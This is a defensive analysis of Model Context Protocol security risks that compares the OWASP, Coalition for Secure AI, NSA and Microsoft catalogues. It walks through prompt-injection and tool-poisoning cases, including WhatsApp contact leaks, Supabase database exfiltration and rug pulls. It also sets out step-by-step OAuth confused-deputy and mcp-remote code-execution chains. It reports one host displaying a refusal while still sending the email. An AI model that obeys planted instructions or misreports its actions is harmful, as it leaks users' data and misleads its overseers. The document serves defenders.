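Invariant Labs also tested WhatsApp in this way, without any malicious server. The attacker needed only the target's phone number. When the agent listed the user's chats, the results included a message from the attacker, and the instructions in it made the agent leak the user's contacts. This took more work than the poisoned description because the researchers had to make their text imitate the end of a message record, so that the rest no longer looked like part of the message. They suggest that training may lead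 models to give tool outputs less authority than tool descriptions, and that outputs are also less prominent in the model's context. These are guesses based on one setup, but they fit the idea that training can weaken the effect of hostile text without removing it.

The Supabase case has the same structure, with a database in place of a messaging service. *Supabase MCP can leak your entire SQL database* (Willison, 2025) describes the setup, which was created by researchers at General Analysis. A developer asks Cursor to list the latest support tickets. Cursor reaches the database through a role that is exempt from row-level security, the rules that decide which rows each user may read. One ticket, written by the attacker, contains instructions for the model. The model follows them, reading private tables and writing their contents into the ticket, where the attacker can see them.

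Willison calls this combination a "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to text that may be malicious, and a way to send data out. Here a single non-malicious server supplied all three, whereas in the attack with the malicious WhatsApp server, the hostile text and the private data came from different servers.

Supabase replied that no customer had reported a leak through MCP and that the protocol does not bypass row-level security. It conceded that a server may run with higher privileges, "as was this case". The two accounts are compatible because the rules were in force but the agent's role was exempt from them, so they did not protect the private rows from the agent. Supabase's claim that the problem isn't specific to MCP is more convincing, since any tool that gives strangers' text to a model with access to private data creates the same problem.

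Supabase also tried to make up for the missing boundary by wrapping query results in warnings not to follow commands in those results. Its engineers tested the warnings on weaker models, which fall for such attacks more easily. The company reports that its guardrails reduced the risk but did not eliminate it. MCP-T4 gives reason to expect this, because the model receives the warnings in the same stream of text as the results.

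Planted text can also spread beyond the first agent that reads it. The NSA warns of workflows in which one agent's output becomes another's input. If the first agent repeats a hidden instruction in its summary, the next agent receives it from another agent and may never see the suspicious document that originally contained it.

### Context that reaches the wrong person

Unlike the other risks, MCP10, Context Injection & Over-Sharing, doesn't require hostile text. OWASP's *MCP Top 10* describes context as a working memory for prompts, retrieved data and intermediate results, which can leak if it is shared or kept too long. The risk's name also includes injection, but the short definition covers only the leak.

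Microsoft's *MCP10* gives the example of a server with many corporate customers. A salesperson at one company asks for a summary of pending deals, and a fault stores the resulting context in another company's session. When an employee there makes an unrelated request, the answer includes the first company's customers and prices. No one in this example attacks the system or intends the leak. The model reads the misplaced text as ordinary context, and the company whose data leaked sees no sign of it. The Asana leak was a real failure of this type.

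The protocol no longer has built-in sessions, but a server can still keep its own memory for each customer and mix up one customer's memory with another's. Microsoft considers preventing this mainly an architectural problem, since Azure has no built-in way to identify the owner of a piece of data.

The Coalition for Secure AI has no entry that matches MCP10. Its closest entry is improper multitenancy, or weak separation between customers. That covers the Asana leak, but not an agent that carries one user's private details from a medical question into a shopping task. The NSA comes closer, warning that overlapping contexts can "leak, blend, or misalign across tasks". It also notes that a client may share information freely among several servers that are not directly connected to each other.

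Over-sharing makes the deliberate attacks worse. The malicious WhatsApp server could steal only what was already in the context, so an agent that keeps less there exposes less data to such an attack. Long-lived memory can also preserve an attacker's instruction, so that the agent can follow it in later, unrelated sessions. Microsoft lists that danger under MCP06, although "context injection" would describe it well.

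### How the definitions overlap

OWASP defines tool poisoning more broadly than the coalition does. OWASP's definition covers an adversary compromising tools, plugins "or their outputs", whereas the coalition's entry covers only metadata, configuration and descriptors.

The difference matters if, for example, a malicious weather server has a harmless description but puts hidden instructions in its error messages. Under OWASP's definition this is tool poisoning (MCP03). It also meets the definition of MCP06, because the error message is untrusted content with hidden instructions. Under the coalition's definitions it is prompt injection, not tool poisoning. It could arguably also be resource content poisoning, if an error message counts as a response from a data source. The vendor Descope agrees with OWASP, and its guide lists error messages, summaries and logs among the places where tool poisoning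 can occur.

Microsoft's *MCP03* is narrower than the OWASP category it explains. It defines the danger in terms of descriptions and other metadata, and its pre-deployment review checks these for hidden instructions. A team that followed only this page could mark MCP03 as complete without inspecting what its tools return, although Microsoft does cover outputs under MCP06.

The coalition's own entries also overlap. It distinguishes resource content poisoning from prompt injection by saying that prompt injection arrives in users' prompts. But its definition of prompt injection includes instructions embedded in resources or tool metadata, which would make both resource content poisoning and tool poisoning special cases of it. The broader definition is better, and it agrees with researchers at Invariant Labs, who introduced tool poisoning as a specialised form of indirect prompt injection.

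Applying the definitions to the cases gives the following result.

| Case | Who wrote the text | OWASP beta | Coalition for Secure AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding tool that steals files | Server's author | MCP03 | Tool poisoning, arguably full schema poisoning |
| WhatsApp, malicious server | Server's operator | MCP03 | Tool poisoning; tool shadowing under MCP-T6 |
| WhatsApp, message only | A stranger with the user's number | MCP06, arguably MCP03 | Resource content poisoning, prompt injection |
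| Supabase support ticket | A customer | MCP06, arguably MCP03 | Resource content poisoning, prompt injection |
| Hostile error message | Server's operator | MCP03 and MCP06 | Prompt injection |
| Asana leak | No attacker | MCP10 | Improper multitenancy |

The OWASP column includes "arguably" because it is unclear whether someone who plants text in a ticket has compromised the tool's output. The tool worked correctly, so MCP06 seems to fit better, but the wording also allows tool poisoning. Two security teams could therefore record the same ten incidents and report quite different numbers for tool poisoning. Microsoft classifies its invoice scenario in another way, under two entries of OWASP's agentic list, tool misuse and supply-chain vulnerabilities.

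Someone responding to an incident needs to know who wrote the text more than which risk category it falls under. If the server's operator wrote it, disconnecting the server ends the attack. If a customer wrote it in a support ticket, disconnecting the server removes a useful tool and leaves the ticket for the next agent that reads it. An incident record should therefore state who wrote the text and how it reached the model before giving the category.

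### Is a boastful description poisoning?

Anyone who writes a tool description wants to influence the model, so influence alone does not make a description a security risk. For example, a weather server's description could truthfully call the server the most accurate source of forecasts and the best choice for any question about the weather. If the user has also connected a rival server with a modest description, the model might never call the rival.

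A vendor's boast about a good product is not poisoning under Invariant Labs' definition, because it contains no malicious instruction. The Coalition for Secure AI also requires malice. OWASP's definition is harder to apply because it includes "misleading, or biased context" that manipulates the model, and a boast is biased. But it also requires an adversary who compromises something, and the vendor has not done that.

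Descope takes the strictest position. Its examples of poisoned descriptions include a sentence telling the model to prefer the tool for any task of a certain kind, alongside one about deleting configuration folders. The first sentence is an instruction with no claim to check, whereas somebody can check whether the weather server is the most accurate, and a model can weigh that claim against others. Instructions to prefer a tool can still be innocent. For example, a company might well want its own payroll server's description to instruct the model to prefer it over a general spreadsheet tool.

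The truthful boast is best classed as advertising. It would become poisoning under OWASP's definition if the vendor knew the claim was false and used it to get the model to choose its tool. It would become poisoning under all three definitions if the description also contained hidden instructions to sabotage the rival's tool or conceal the choice from the user, because the vendor would then be doing what the attacker did with the email tool.

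Advertising in a tool description can still disadvantage the user. If it leads the model to always choose one weather service, that company receives all the weather queries, along with any travel plans the model includes in them, and may charge for each call. Two vendors with truthful descriptions may also compete by making them more enthusiastic, and the user never sees why the model chooses one over the other. An organisation that cares which service gets its data can connect only that one.

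## Which risks come from credentials, permissions, server code and missing logs?

Five of OWASP's ten categories are familiar from web security: leaked secrets (MCP01), excessive permissions (MCP02), injected commands (MCP05), weak checks on callers (MCP07) and missing logs (MCP08). Attackers can exploit most of these weaknesses without deceiving a model. Agents make them worse because one agent often has access to several systems and acts in them without a person watching each step.

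The three main catalogues divide these problems differently, so the matches below are approximate.

| Problem | OWASP beta | Coalition for Secure AI | NSA concern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaked tokens and secrets | MCP01 | MCP-T1, MCP-T5 | Token and session security |
| Excessive permissions | MCP02 | MCP-T2 | Access control, approval workflows |
| Injected commands | MCP05 | MCP-T3 | Insecure serialisation |
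| Weak checks on callers | MCP07 | MCP-T1, MCP-T2, MCP-T7, MCP-T8 | Access control, token and session security |
| Missing records | MCP08 | MCP-T12 | Audit logs |
| Exhausted resources | No category | MCP-T10 | Denial of service |

### Tokens and secrets

Microsoft's *MCP01* illustrates the risk of exposed credentials with a developer called Nelson, who writes a database password into a server's code to save time while testing. Nelson then publishes the code on GitHub. Bots find the password within hours, and by morning attackers have downloaded the customer database and are demanding a ransom. Nelson could have made the same mistake with any program that uses a database.

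Agents add new places from which a secret can leak. If a model reads a settings file that contains a key, the key stays in the model's context, and OWASP warns that attackers may then retrieve it through prompt injection. Debugging traces and logs of the messages between client and server can also contain the key.

The Coalition for Secure AI is more worried about servers that collect credentials. A server that connects an agent to email, files and a database needs access to all three, and it may store the credentials together without encrypting or regularly replacing them. Anyone who breaks into that server can then reach every service behind it. The coalition adds under MCP-T5 that an attacker with partial access can match records from different services to build a profile of a person, then use it for extortion or convincing phishing messages.

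The NSA focuses on what happens after a token is stolen. MCP servers rely on bearer tokens, which work for whoever holds them. The protocol recommended that tokens expire and that operators replace them, but it required neither. It also did not specify how to revoke a token or prevent its reuse. *OWASP Has Mapped MCP Risk. Enterprises Still Have to Govern It*, a guide from the vendor Obot, points out that these criticisms concern the November 2025 specification.

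### Permissions that grow

OWASP's *MCP02:2025* defines scope creep as the gradual expansion of permissions that were originally temporary or narrow. A scope is a named permission attached to a token, such as the right to change a code repository. Permissions may expand because someone widens them for convenience, or by accident as settings change.

In one of OWASP's scenarios, a developer gives an agent write access to a repository for a temporary test. Later, a malicious contributor proposes a code change, and the agent, which still has write access, merges it automatically. The change adds a harmful dependency, and the company's deployment system releases it. An agent may use any permission that helps it finish a task, including a leftover one that an employee might never use.

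In another scenario, an attacker finds an agent's long-lived token in a log and uses an exposed internal interface to give the agent more permissions. The agent then creates new accounts and sends data out. This incident belongs under both MCP01 and MCP02. OWASP's page also mixes the two, since its list of scope creep's effects begins with the words "Exposure of authentication tokens can lead to", which probably came from a draft of MCP01.

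The coalition's MCP-T2 also covers permissions that were too broad from the start. Server developers often ask for wide access to keep the server flexible, as with the GitHub server that the NSA criticises for its blanket access to private and public repositories. MCP02 is the closest OWASP category, although these permissions did not expand over time.

MCP-T2 also includes missing checks on individual records. A server might confirm that a caller may read invoices without checking whether the caller may read the one requested. With an agent, the model supplies the invoice number, which it may have taken from a hostile document.

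Risk can also grow while the permissions stay the same. The NSA gives the example of a simple weather server that a developer deploys without restrictions. The lack of restrictions becomes a risk when someone later repurposes the server to process sensitive data about people or equipment at a location. The NSA is also concerned that a server the user has already approved can often gain new abilities or reach new data without new approval.

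### Who is calling, and for whom?

OWASP covers authentication and authorisation together in MCP07, while the Coalition for Secure AI treats them separately in MCP-T1 and MCP-T2. Agents complicate both because a request may pass from a user to an agent, then to a server and then to a database. If the database receives only the server's identity, it cannot apply the user's permissions. The coalition therefore wants every request to be traceable along the whole chain.

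Microsoft's *MCP07* describes a company with one server for human resources and another for finance, both of which accept tokens from the same identity provider. An attacker tricks someone into giving up a token for the human resources server and presents it to the finance server. The finance server checks that the token is valid but not which server it was issued for, so it lets the attacker in.

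MCP-T7 and MCP-T8 cover the connection between client and server. Under MCP-T7, an attacker might intercept unencrypted messages or reuse a session identifier. MCP-T8 includes local servers that accept connections from the whole network when they only need them from the same machine. It also includes DNS rebinding, in which a malicious website switches its domain name to the address of the visitor's computer. The browser then treats the local server as part of that website and lets the page's scripts send it requests. For local servers, the coalition strongly recommends using the standard input and output streams, because they open no network port that a web page could reach.

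### The Asana fault

A server can identify its callers correctly and still give them the wrong data. The coalition attributes the Asana leak to a flaw in tenant isolation, the separation between customers on a shared server. Its figure of 1,000 affected enterprises is an upper limit and does not show how many customers saw someone else's data.

The coalition lists improper multitenancy under both access control (MCP-T2) and network isolation (MCP-T8). In OWASP's list, it fits both MCP07, which includes failures to enforce access controls, and MCP10. An incident report that used only MCP10 would record what happened to the data but not what had to be fixed.

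For multi-tenant services, the coalition advises organisations to choose servers hosted by the service provider, such as GitHub's own server for GitHub. This removes an extra company from the chain, but it does not help when the provider's code fails to keep customers' data separate, as happened with Asana's own server. Customers cannot fix that code, but they can limit the data their agents can reach through the server.

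### The confused deputy

A server can also misuse authority that a user gave it for a legitimate purpose. This problem, called the confused deputy, is the first attack described in the Model Context Protocol (2025) project's security guidance. It affects servers that act as OAuth proxies, which handle logins to another service for many clients.

Developers build these proxies because some identity services, such as Microsoft's Entra ID, do not let unfamiliar programs register themselves. The developer registers the proxy with the identity service once, and new clients then register with the proxy. Positive Technologies' *PT-2025-45698 · Pypi · Fastmcp* (2025) describes a flaw in this arrangement in FastMCP, a toolkit for building servers. The flaw has a severity score of 7.3 out of 10.

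An attack on a careless proxy could go as follows:

1. Alice connects her usual client to her company's file service through the proxy. The service asks whether the proxy may use her account, and she agrees. It stores a cookie in her browser so that it need not ask again.
2. An attacker registers another client with the proxy and gives a website under the attacker's control as its return address.
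3. The attacker sends Alice a link that starts a login for this client, and she clicks it.
4. The proxy sends her browser to the file service under the proxy's usual identity. The service finds the cookie and skips the question.
5. The service returns a login code to the proxy. The proxy issues a code of its own and sends it to the attacker's return address.
6. The attacker exchanges that code for a token and can now use the proxy with Alice's access.

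Alice had approved the proxy but not the attacker's client. The file service could not distinguish the attacker's request from a legitimate one because both came from the proxy. The proxy could have stopped the attack by requiring Alice's approval for each new client before forwarding the login.

An ordinary website usually deals with a few login partners that its developers know, but a tool server may have to accept clients its developers have never heard of. This makes the registration step more exposed. *The MCP AuthN/Z Nightmare* (2026), by the security company Doyensec, warns that attackers could target this step with false metadata or altered return addresses. It cites two flaws in the workers-oauth-provider library. CVE-2025-4143 was a failure to check return addresses properly. CVE-2025-4144 let attackers bypass PKCE, a check that the program collecting a token is the one that started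 the login. PKCE alone would not have protected Alice, because the attacker's own client started the login.

The coalition lists the confused deputy under MCP-T1 and mentions it again under MCP-T9, which covers misplaced trust. OWASP's beta has no separate category for it, and the closest category is MCP07.

### Why a server must not pass on the user's token

The protocol forbids a server from accepting a client's token for another service, such as a calendar, and forwarding it unchanged to that service. Developers may be tempted to do this because it is simpler than building a proxy.

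The shortcut works only if the server accepts tokens issued for the calendar. The server can then no longer require tokens issued for itself, so a calendar token stolen from an unrelated program would also work. Microsoft's finance server had this flaw.

The calendar service also receives the same client token whether a request comes from the client or the server, so its logs may attribute the request to the wrong program. Anyone with the token can also bypass the server's own restrictions. If the server allows only reading but the token also allows deletion, they can delete appointments by going directly to the calendar service.

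The Coalition for Secure AI recommends token exchange, in which the tool server presents the user's token to the authorisation server and receives a new one for the next service. The new token can have narrower permissions and identify both the user and the tool server. A dishonest operator could still misuse it, but it would give the operator less access and make the misuse easier to trace.

### Input that a model has changed but not cleaned

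Command injection falls under OWASP's MCP05 and the coalition's MCP-T3. The coalition warns developers against trusting input that has passed through a model, because the model "transforms but doesn't sanitize" it.

Suppose an agent has a tool for searching log files, and someone asks it to search a file whose name contains a second command. The model may correct the request's spelling, remove the polite phrases and produce a well-formed tool call with the file name in the correct field, but the name still contains the second command. A server that pastes the name into a command line will run that command.

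Cleaning input means applying a rule that gives the same result every time, such as rejecting any file name that is not on a list. A model may refuse a request that contains a suspicious name, but it may also miss the name. It can even make the input more dangerous. If the user's message contains an encoded command, the model might decode it, and a filter that checked only the original message would not catch it. The server therefore has to check what the model produces.

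Unlike prompt injection, this problem has a dependable solution. A developer can pass the file name to the search program as a separate argument, so the operating system never interprets it as a command. Microsoft's *MCP05* recommends parameterised commands for this reason and warns against relying mainly on software that inspects content for attacks.

Attackers can put dangerous input in a less obvious parameter. The NSA gives the example of a mathematics agent: the problem and the answer both look valid, but an attacker has altered a "context" parameter to make the tool read or write files. The agency also reports real cases in which open-source agents ran arbitrary commands from unchecked tool parameters.

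The NSA raises a related concern about serialisation. A program that carelessly unpacks structured data may run code hidden in it, a problem that predates agents. Agents add another risk, because a model reading the data may follow an instruction in a comment that a conventional program would ignore.

### CVE-2025-6514: a server attacks the client

Command injection can also let a server attack the machine that connects to it. JFrog's *Critical RCE Vulnerability in mcp-remote* (2025) describes such a flaw in mcp-remote, a program that lets a host that supports only local servers connect to remote ones. RCE, or remote code execution, is the ability to run code on someone else's machine. JFrog, a software company whose researchers found the flaw, gives it a severity score of 9.6.

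The attack runs as follows:

1. The user adds a remote server's address to the host's settings, and the host starts mcp-remote.
2. The server refuses the first request and asks for a login.
3. mcp-remote asks the server for the address of its login page.
4. The malicious server replies with an address that contains a command.
5. mcp-remote gives the address to a software package that opens web pages. On Windows, the package puts the address into an instruction for PowerShell, a program that runs commands.
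6. PowerShell runs the attacker's command while it is interpreting the address.

The code that handled web addresses replaced spaces with other characters, which broke any command with several parts. JFrog's researchers got around this by replacing "http" with an invented prefix, which kept the spaces intact. Like the model in the log-search example, the code changed the input without making it safe.

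On macOS and Linux, the researchers could start programs but had limited control over what those programs did. The flaw affected versions 0.0.5 to 0.1.15, and version 0.1.16 fixed it. Even if the server was honest, an attacker on the same local network could alter its replies if the connection was unencrypted. In the vulnerability record at GCVE (2025), CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, listed no exploitation, but it made that assessment on the day the flaw became public, so the assessment doesn't cover later attacks.

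This attack used the login procedure, so requiring a login would not have prevented it. It involved no model and did not require the user to call a tool. Reviewers would have found nothing in the server's tool descriptions, and a confirmation step before each tool call would have come too late.

The case also shows a gap in OWASP's definition of MCP05, which begins with an AI agent constructing a command. Here, an ordinary program constructed it. The coalition's MCP-T3 covers the flaw as written. MCP05 is still the right category for a team using OWASP's beta, because the mistake and the fix are the same.

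### The dispute over the local transport

The host starts a local server by running a command from its settings, and the protocol's software kits provide a function for this. In April 2026, the security company OX Security argued that this design is a critical vulnerability in the protocol itself. The company's *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains* calls it an "architectural design decision" that every developer using the kits inherits.

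The command is dangerous when an outsider can choose it. According to ITPro's *AI agents using Anthropic MCP could be a vector for supply chain*, OX Security's researchers began with a feature of GPT Researcher, an AI research program, that let developers configure their own local server. OX's *MCP Supply Chain Advisory* describes similar products with public web interfaces, where a visitor can enter a command as if adding a server and the machine behind the website runs it.

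OX Security reports that its researchers ran commands on six live commercial platforms. Its table has ten entries for flaws in individual products and marks three as patched. The table gives the same number, CVE-2026-33224, to two products, Bisheng and Jaaz, so it is worth checking the number before relying on it. The company also contradicts itself about Cursor. One passage includes it among the editors that an attacker could exploit without a click, while another says this was possible only in Windsurf.

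OX's figures for the scale of the problem are less convincing than its demonstrations. It counts more than 150 million downloads and estimates that up to 200,000 instances are vulnerable. But a download does not show that an outsider can change the start command, and in many desktop installations only the user can.

According to OX, Anthropic called the behaviour "expected" and declined to change the protocol. Anthropic held that the design is a secure default and that developers are responsible for cleaning the input. flyingpenguin's *Ox Security Report* quotes similar answers from several other software makers. FastMCP replied that the transport "spawns a subprocess by design", and LangChain, which makes a toolkit for building agents, said that application authors must check untrusted input. Cursor pointed out that its users have to accept changes to the settings file. The post describes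 this agreement as a failure of imagination and reports that Anthropic later updated its security policy to advise caution when using such adapters.

The two sides disagree more about who should enforce safe use than about the mechanism. Penligent, another security vendor, distinguishes the intended use, in which a fixed command starts a server, from the unsafe use, in which untrusted input reaches that command. OX makes the same distinction when it advises developers to block such input or restrict it to commands they have already approved.

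OX proposes that the kits accept only commands from an approved list or from a manifest, a file that declares in advance what may run. It has a good argument for enforcing this in the kits. Many separate teams made the same mistake, and a change there would protect products whose developers had never considered the problem.

However, a list of permitted commands is hard to write, as one of the ten flaws in OX's table shows. The agent framework Upsonic already had such a list, but the researchers bypassed it through the arguments of `npx` and `npm`, which can download and run other software. Many legitimate servers start with `npx`, including mcp-remote in JFrog's example, so forbidding it would break them, but allowing it with any arguments permits almost anything. Anthropic is right that a general-purpose kit cannot specify in advance which commands an application should run. The kit could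 still make unsafe use harder by default, and the number of affected products is a good reason to make that change.

The coalition's advice to use this transport for local servers remains sound, because the transport protects a running server from web pages and other machines that try to contact it. OX's attacks happen earlier, when someone chooses which program to start.

### How to file a design choice

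A catalogue should separate the design from the flaws it makes likely. For the local transport, the entry could be called "untrusted input reaches the command that starts a server" and placed under MCP05 or MCP-T3. It should state that the maintainers intend the kit to run the command it receives, and that OX disputes whether this is safe. The affected products can appear as examples, each with its own CVE number, affected versions and fix.

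This arrangement also helps in rating severity. A desktop application whose user typed in one fixed command has little exposure to this attack, while a public website that lets any visitor add a server may give strangers control of the machine. Rating the whole protocol "critical" would hide this difference and leave security teams with nothing specific to patch. Omitting the entry because the maintainers consider the behaviour intended would be worse, because the individual products do have flaws.

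The coalition's catalogue already includes design assumptions, such as MCP-T9, which would be a suitable second category here. The paper appeared three months before OX's report. Its only threat specific to the standard streams is a program hijacking an open stream.

### Running out of money or capacity

OWASP's beta has no category for attacks that exhaust resources, but the coalition covers them in MCP-T10. Agents are also exposed to a financial version called denial of wallet, in which an attacker triggers enough paid calls to models or tools to leave the victim with a large bill. One cheap request can start a long chain of such calls, and the protocol sets no limit on their number or cost.

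The NSA adds that an attack made up of legitimate but very complex tasks is hard to distinguish from heavy normal use. Even without an attacker, an agent may retry a payment and pay twice if the first payment succeeds but its confirmation is lost. The protocol does not ensure that repeating a request has no further effect, so developers have to prevent such duplicates themselves.

### Missing records

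OWASP's *MCP08:2025* describes a compromised healthcare agent that exports small amounts of patient data through legitimate tool calls. Someone has switched off detailed logging, and nobody notices for months. In another scenario, an agent that checks compliance is retrained several times and gradually begins to approve actions that break company policy. An audit reveals this months later.

Logs for ordinary software record which program did what, but investigating an agent also requires knowing what the model had read when it chose an action. OWASP lists seven essential log fields: the time, the agent, the session, the tool, the parameters, a summary of the response and, where applicable, the user. The Coalition for Secure AI also wants logs to include the prompt that led to the call. OWASP's list omits the prompt, although its checklist includes a failure to capture prompts as a warning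 sign.

Even a log that includes the prompt may not explain an attack. In the WhatsApp attack, the user only asked the agent to send a greeting, and the harmful instructions were in another server's tool description. The seven fields would show a message to an unfamiliar number but not why the agent sent it. OWASP separately recommends "context snapshots", which could preserve the description that the model read.

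The NSA found that many implementations keep no logs or record only minimal operational details. The July 2026 revision makes some logging easier. Obot explains that HTTP requests now carry the tool's name in a header, so a gateway can record it without opening the message. The header does not include the tool's arguments, which is where Invariant Labs' adding tool hid a stolen key, and local servers that use standard streams have no HTTP headers. The revision also removed protocol-level sessions, so an application has to supply its own identifier for OWASP's session field.

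More detailed logs can increase the risk of exposed secrets (MCP01), because a record of every parameter may include passwords and patients' names. OWASP recommends masking sensitive fields and treats turning off logs to protect privacy as a fault. Masking works well for a password in a field called "password", but it may miss a private key in a free-text note, and anyone who can read the logs may then be able to read the key.

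## How do the catalogues treat unofficial, unvetted and altered servers?

Logs cover only the servers a security team knows about. An employee can connect an agent to a new server by adding a few lines to a settings file, and an outside developer can change a server long after the team approved it. OWASP's beta has a category for servers outside the organisation's oversight (MCP09) and one for tampered software (MCP04), but none for unofficial servers.

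### OWASP's MCP09 and MCP04

OWASP defines shadow MCP servers as "unapproved or unsupervised deployments" that operate "outside the organization's formal security governance". Developers, researchers and data scientists often set them up for an experiment or for convenience, frequently with default passwords and loose settings. Because the definition includes "unsupervised" deployments, it also covers servers that were once approved but have not been reviewed since.

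The short definition of MCP04 reads: "A compromised dependency can alter agent behavior or introduce execution-level backdoors." A dependency is software that another program needs in order to run, and a backdoor is a hidden function that serves an attacker. OWASP's *Software Supply Chain Attacks & Dependency Tampering*, the detailed page for the category, is much broader than this sentence. It covers servers, connectors, plug-ins and software kits, along with the systems that build and distribute them. Its four scenarios are:

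- A popular open-source connector receives a malicious update and sends customer-support transcripts to an attacker.
- An attacker breaks into a package registry and replaces certain versions of a library, which then adds instructions to the agents' shared memory.
- An attacker publishes a package with the same name as a company's internal plug-in, and the developers' software downloads the public one.
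- An attacker breaks into a company's build system and adds tools that call destructive functions.

Microsoft's *Software Supply Chain Attacks & Dependency Tampering* describes an attack that is harder to guard against. A team builds its own server using a small utility package that one person maintains. An attacker takes over the maintainer's account on npm, the public JavaScript package registry, and publishes a version that copies the team's cloud credentials during installation. Within hours, the attacker is running cryptocurrency miners at the team's expense. The team wrote the server itself and the maintainer was honest, so checking either author's reputation would have found nothing wrong.

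### Zombie servers and other entries in the coalition's list

The Coalition for Secure AI defines shadow servers as "unauthorized, unmonitored, or hidden" instances. Three of its categories include them, and MCP-T11, on the supply chain, describes them most fully. Organisations commonly download servers from third-party repositories without verifying a cryptographic signature, install them without a security review and leave them running indefinitely. These practices create shadow servers and "zombie servers", which remain active after their owners have declared them obsolete. They also let in malicious packages that pose as legitimate tools.

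A zombie server is one that nobody switched off after a newer server replaced it. It may have been properly approved and carefully managed, but it is now a risk because it keeps its credentials and no longer gets security fixes. OWASP has no name for this, although "unsupervised" in MCP09 would usually cover it.

The coalition spreads its other entries on altered and imitation servers across different categories. Its table puts look-alike names under MCP-T6. Rug pulls appear among the examples for MCP-T6 and in the definition of threat 32, "Dependency/Update Attack", which the table puts under MCP-T8. Neither threat is in the table's row for MCP-T11, where a reader would probably look first for supply-chain problems. Searching the paper for the name of the attack is safer than relying on the category.

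### What the NSA tells organisations to look for

The NSA recommends regular network scans for four kinds of server:

- unauthenticated servers, which anyone can use without logging in
- vulnerable servers, which have known flaws or run outdated versions
- unauthorised servers, which somebody installed outside the approved procedure for changes
- servers with unregulated internet connections, in either direction

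One forgotten server can belong to all four groups. Servers may change the network port they use, so the agency advises repeating the scans and comparing the results. It names MCP Scanner, Ramparts, CyberMCP and Proximity as scanners that can do this.

A network scan alone will miss many third-party servers, because a local server that uses the standard input and output streams opens no network port. To find those servers, a security team has to inspect the settings files of the hosts on employees' machines.

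The NSA also warns about abandoned projects. According to the protocol's documentation, many popular servers no longer have active maintainers, including some that handle files, control web browsers or connect to productivity services. Such servers may still work perfectly, so users have little reason to replace them. The agency advises choosing supported projects, putting their code through the organisation's strictest review and running them locally where possible.

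### Approval and trust are different questions

Whether a server deserves trust depends on its code, the people who control it and how well they protect it, not on whether the organisation approved it. Discussions of shadow servers often merge approval with trustworthiness, as if an unapproved server must be dangerous and an approved one must be safe. Four cases show how the two can differ.

*Shadow MCP Servers*, Microsoft's guide to MCP09, describes a data science team that sets up a server for a conference demonstration and then forgets about it. The server has no authentication, is exposed to the public internet and has the admin password "conference123". Three months later, an outside researcher finds it, along with credentials for the company's internal databases. A manager may well have approved the demonstration, but nobody approved three months of public access. Although honest colleagues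 set up the server, it did not deserve trust because anyone could get in.

If the security team reviews and approves an outside server and its developer later adds code that steals data, MCP04 applies. MCP09 does not apply as long as the team is still supervising the server. A search for shadow servers would not flag it, because the inventory correctly lists it as approved.

In another company, an employee installs a server written by a volunteer for the company's calendar service without asking anyone. This is a shadow server under OWASP's definition, but whether it deserves trust is unknown until someone reads the code. The sensible response is to disconnect it during the review, then either approve it or find the employee an alternative.

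Finally, an employee connects the company's agent to a server that GitHub runs. The coalition prefers a provider's own server to a third party's, so there is some reason to trust it. But nobody has decided which code repositories the agent may reach, and nobody will know to withdraw the access when the employee leaves. MCP09 may or may not apply, because OWASP's definition refers to "deployments" and the employee only connected to a server that was already running. Microsoft explicitly includes "client-connected servers" that bypass normal review. Microsoft's reading is more useful, because the company's data is just as exposed whether the employee deploys a server or connects to an existing one.

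| Case | Did the organisation approve it? | Does it deserve trust? | OWASP beta |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-house demo still running | Not for continued use | No, anyone can get in | MCP09, MCP07 |
| Approved outside server that turns harmful | Yes | Not any more | MCP04, plus MCP03 if the tool's text misleads the model |
| Unofficial server that an employee installed | No | Unknown until review | MCP09 |
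| Provider's own server, connected without approval | No | Probably, with limited access | MCP09 on Microsoft's reading |

An inventory of servers therefore needs separate columns for approval and for the result of the latest review, with a date beside each.

### Shadow servers and tool shadowing

Shadow servers and tool shadowing have similar names but are largely unrelated. In tool shadowing, one tool's description changes how the model uses another. An approved server can do this, and most shadow servers probably never do.

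Li and Gao (2025), in *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol*, tested tool shadowing on four hosts with up to three models each, running every combination five times. A malicious addition tool gave the model a false rule about email, as in Invariant Labs' test. The attack worked in most combinations on Cursor, Windsurf and Cline. Claude Desktop was the only host that sometimes blocked the call, though in some cases it displayed a refusal and sent the email anyway. The researchers designed these runs to show that the attack is feasible, and five runs per combination are too few to give a reliable success rate.

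Other lists add to the confusion over names. *Exposed by Design* (2026), a study of servers on the public internet, puts both "shadow tool registration" and rug pulls under tool poisoning in its ten-part scheme. It also gives tool poisoning the code MCP01, which OWASP uses for leaked secrets.

### How a rug pull works

In the WhatsApp attack, a server changed its tool description after the user had approved it. The same thing can happen to a server's code. Many local servers start with `npx`, and Li and Gao point out that this command fetches the newest release from npm each time if the settings ask for the version tagged "latest". A rug pull could then go as follows:

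1. A developer publishes a harmless server on npm.
2. A company reviews the code and approves the server. The host's settings ask for the latest version.
3. The developer publishes a new version that contains harmful code, a misleading tool description or both. Someone who has stolen the developer's account could also do this.
4. The next time the host starts the server, `npx` downloads the new version and runs it.
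5. The host asks for the list of tools and passes the new descriptions to the model. None of the four hosts in Li and Gao's tests validated updated descriptions.

The company's records still show an approved server with the right name, but the server no longer runs the code that the reviewers read. Pinning the version number in the settings would prevent this for a local server, but not for a remote one, because the remote server's operator controls the code.

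Harmless changes are so common that a change alone is weak evidence of the developer's intentions. In *Same Name, Different Server*, Kraishan (2026) examined all 21,643 servers in the official MCP Registry in August 2026. Among those with more than one version, 51.1% had changed what they advertised between versions, and 40.6% had done so silently. Most of these changes were presumably ordinary development. A host that asked users for approval again after each change would interrupt them often, and they might start approving without reading.

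Kraishan found that 4.2% of the servers had redirected their remote address to a different host while keeping the same identity in the registry, a rarer change that deserves more suspicion. The protocol does not tell installed clients about the redirect. The operator may simply have changed cloud providers, but somebody else may now run the server and receive everything the agent sends to it, in which case the old approval was for a different operator.

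### How name collisions work

A name can mislead a person who is choosing a server or a host that is choosing a tool. A 2026 record from OSV, a public database of vulnerabilities and malicious packages, gives an example of the former. The MCP project had an official server for PostgreSQL, a widely used database, and its package name began with the publisher's prefix. Somebody published a package called `mcp-server-postgres`, without the prefix. OSV's *MAL-2026-5481* (2026) describes what followed for anyone who installed it:

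1. The user, or an AI coding assistant, asks npm for the shorter name.
2. npm downloads the impostor, whose settings contain a command to run immediately after installation.
3. The command runs a script that collects details such as the computer's name and sends them to an outside address.

The harm occurs before the host starts the server. The coalition adds that a model can cause this kind of mistake by inventing a plausible name that an attacker may already have registered.

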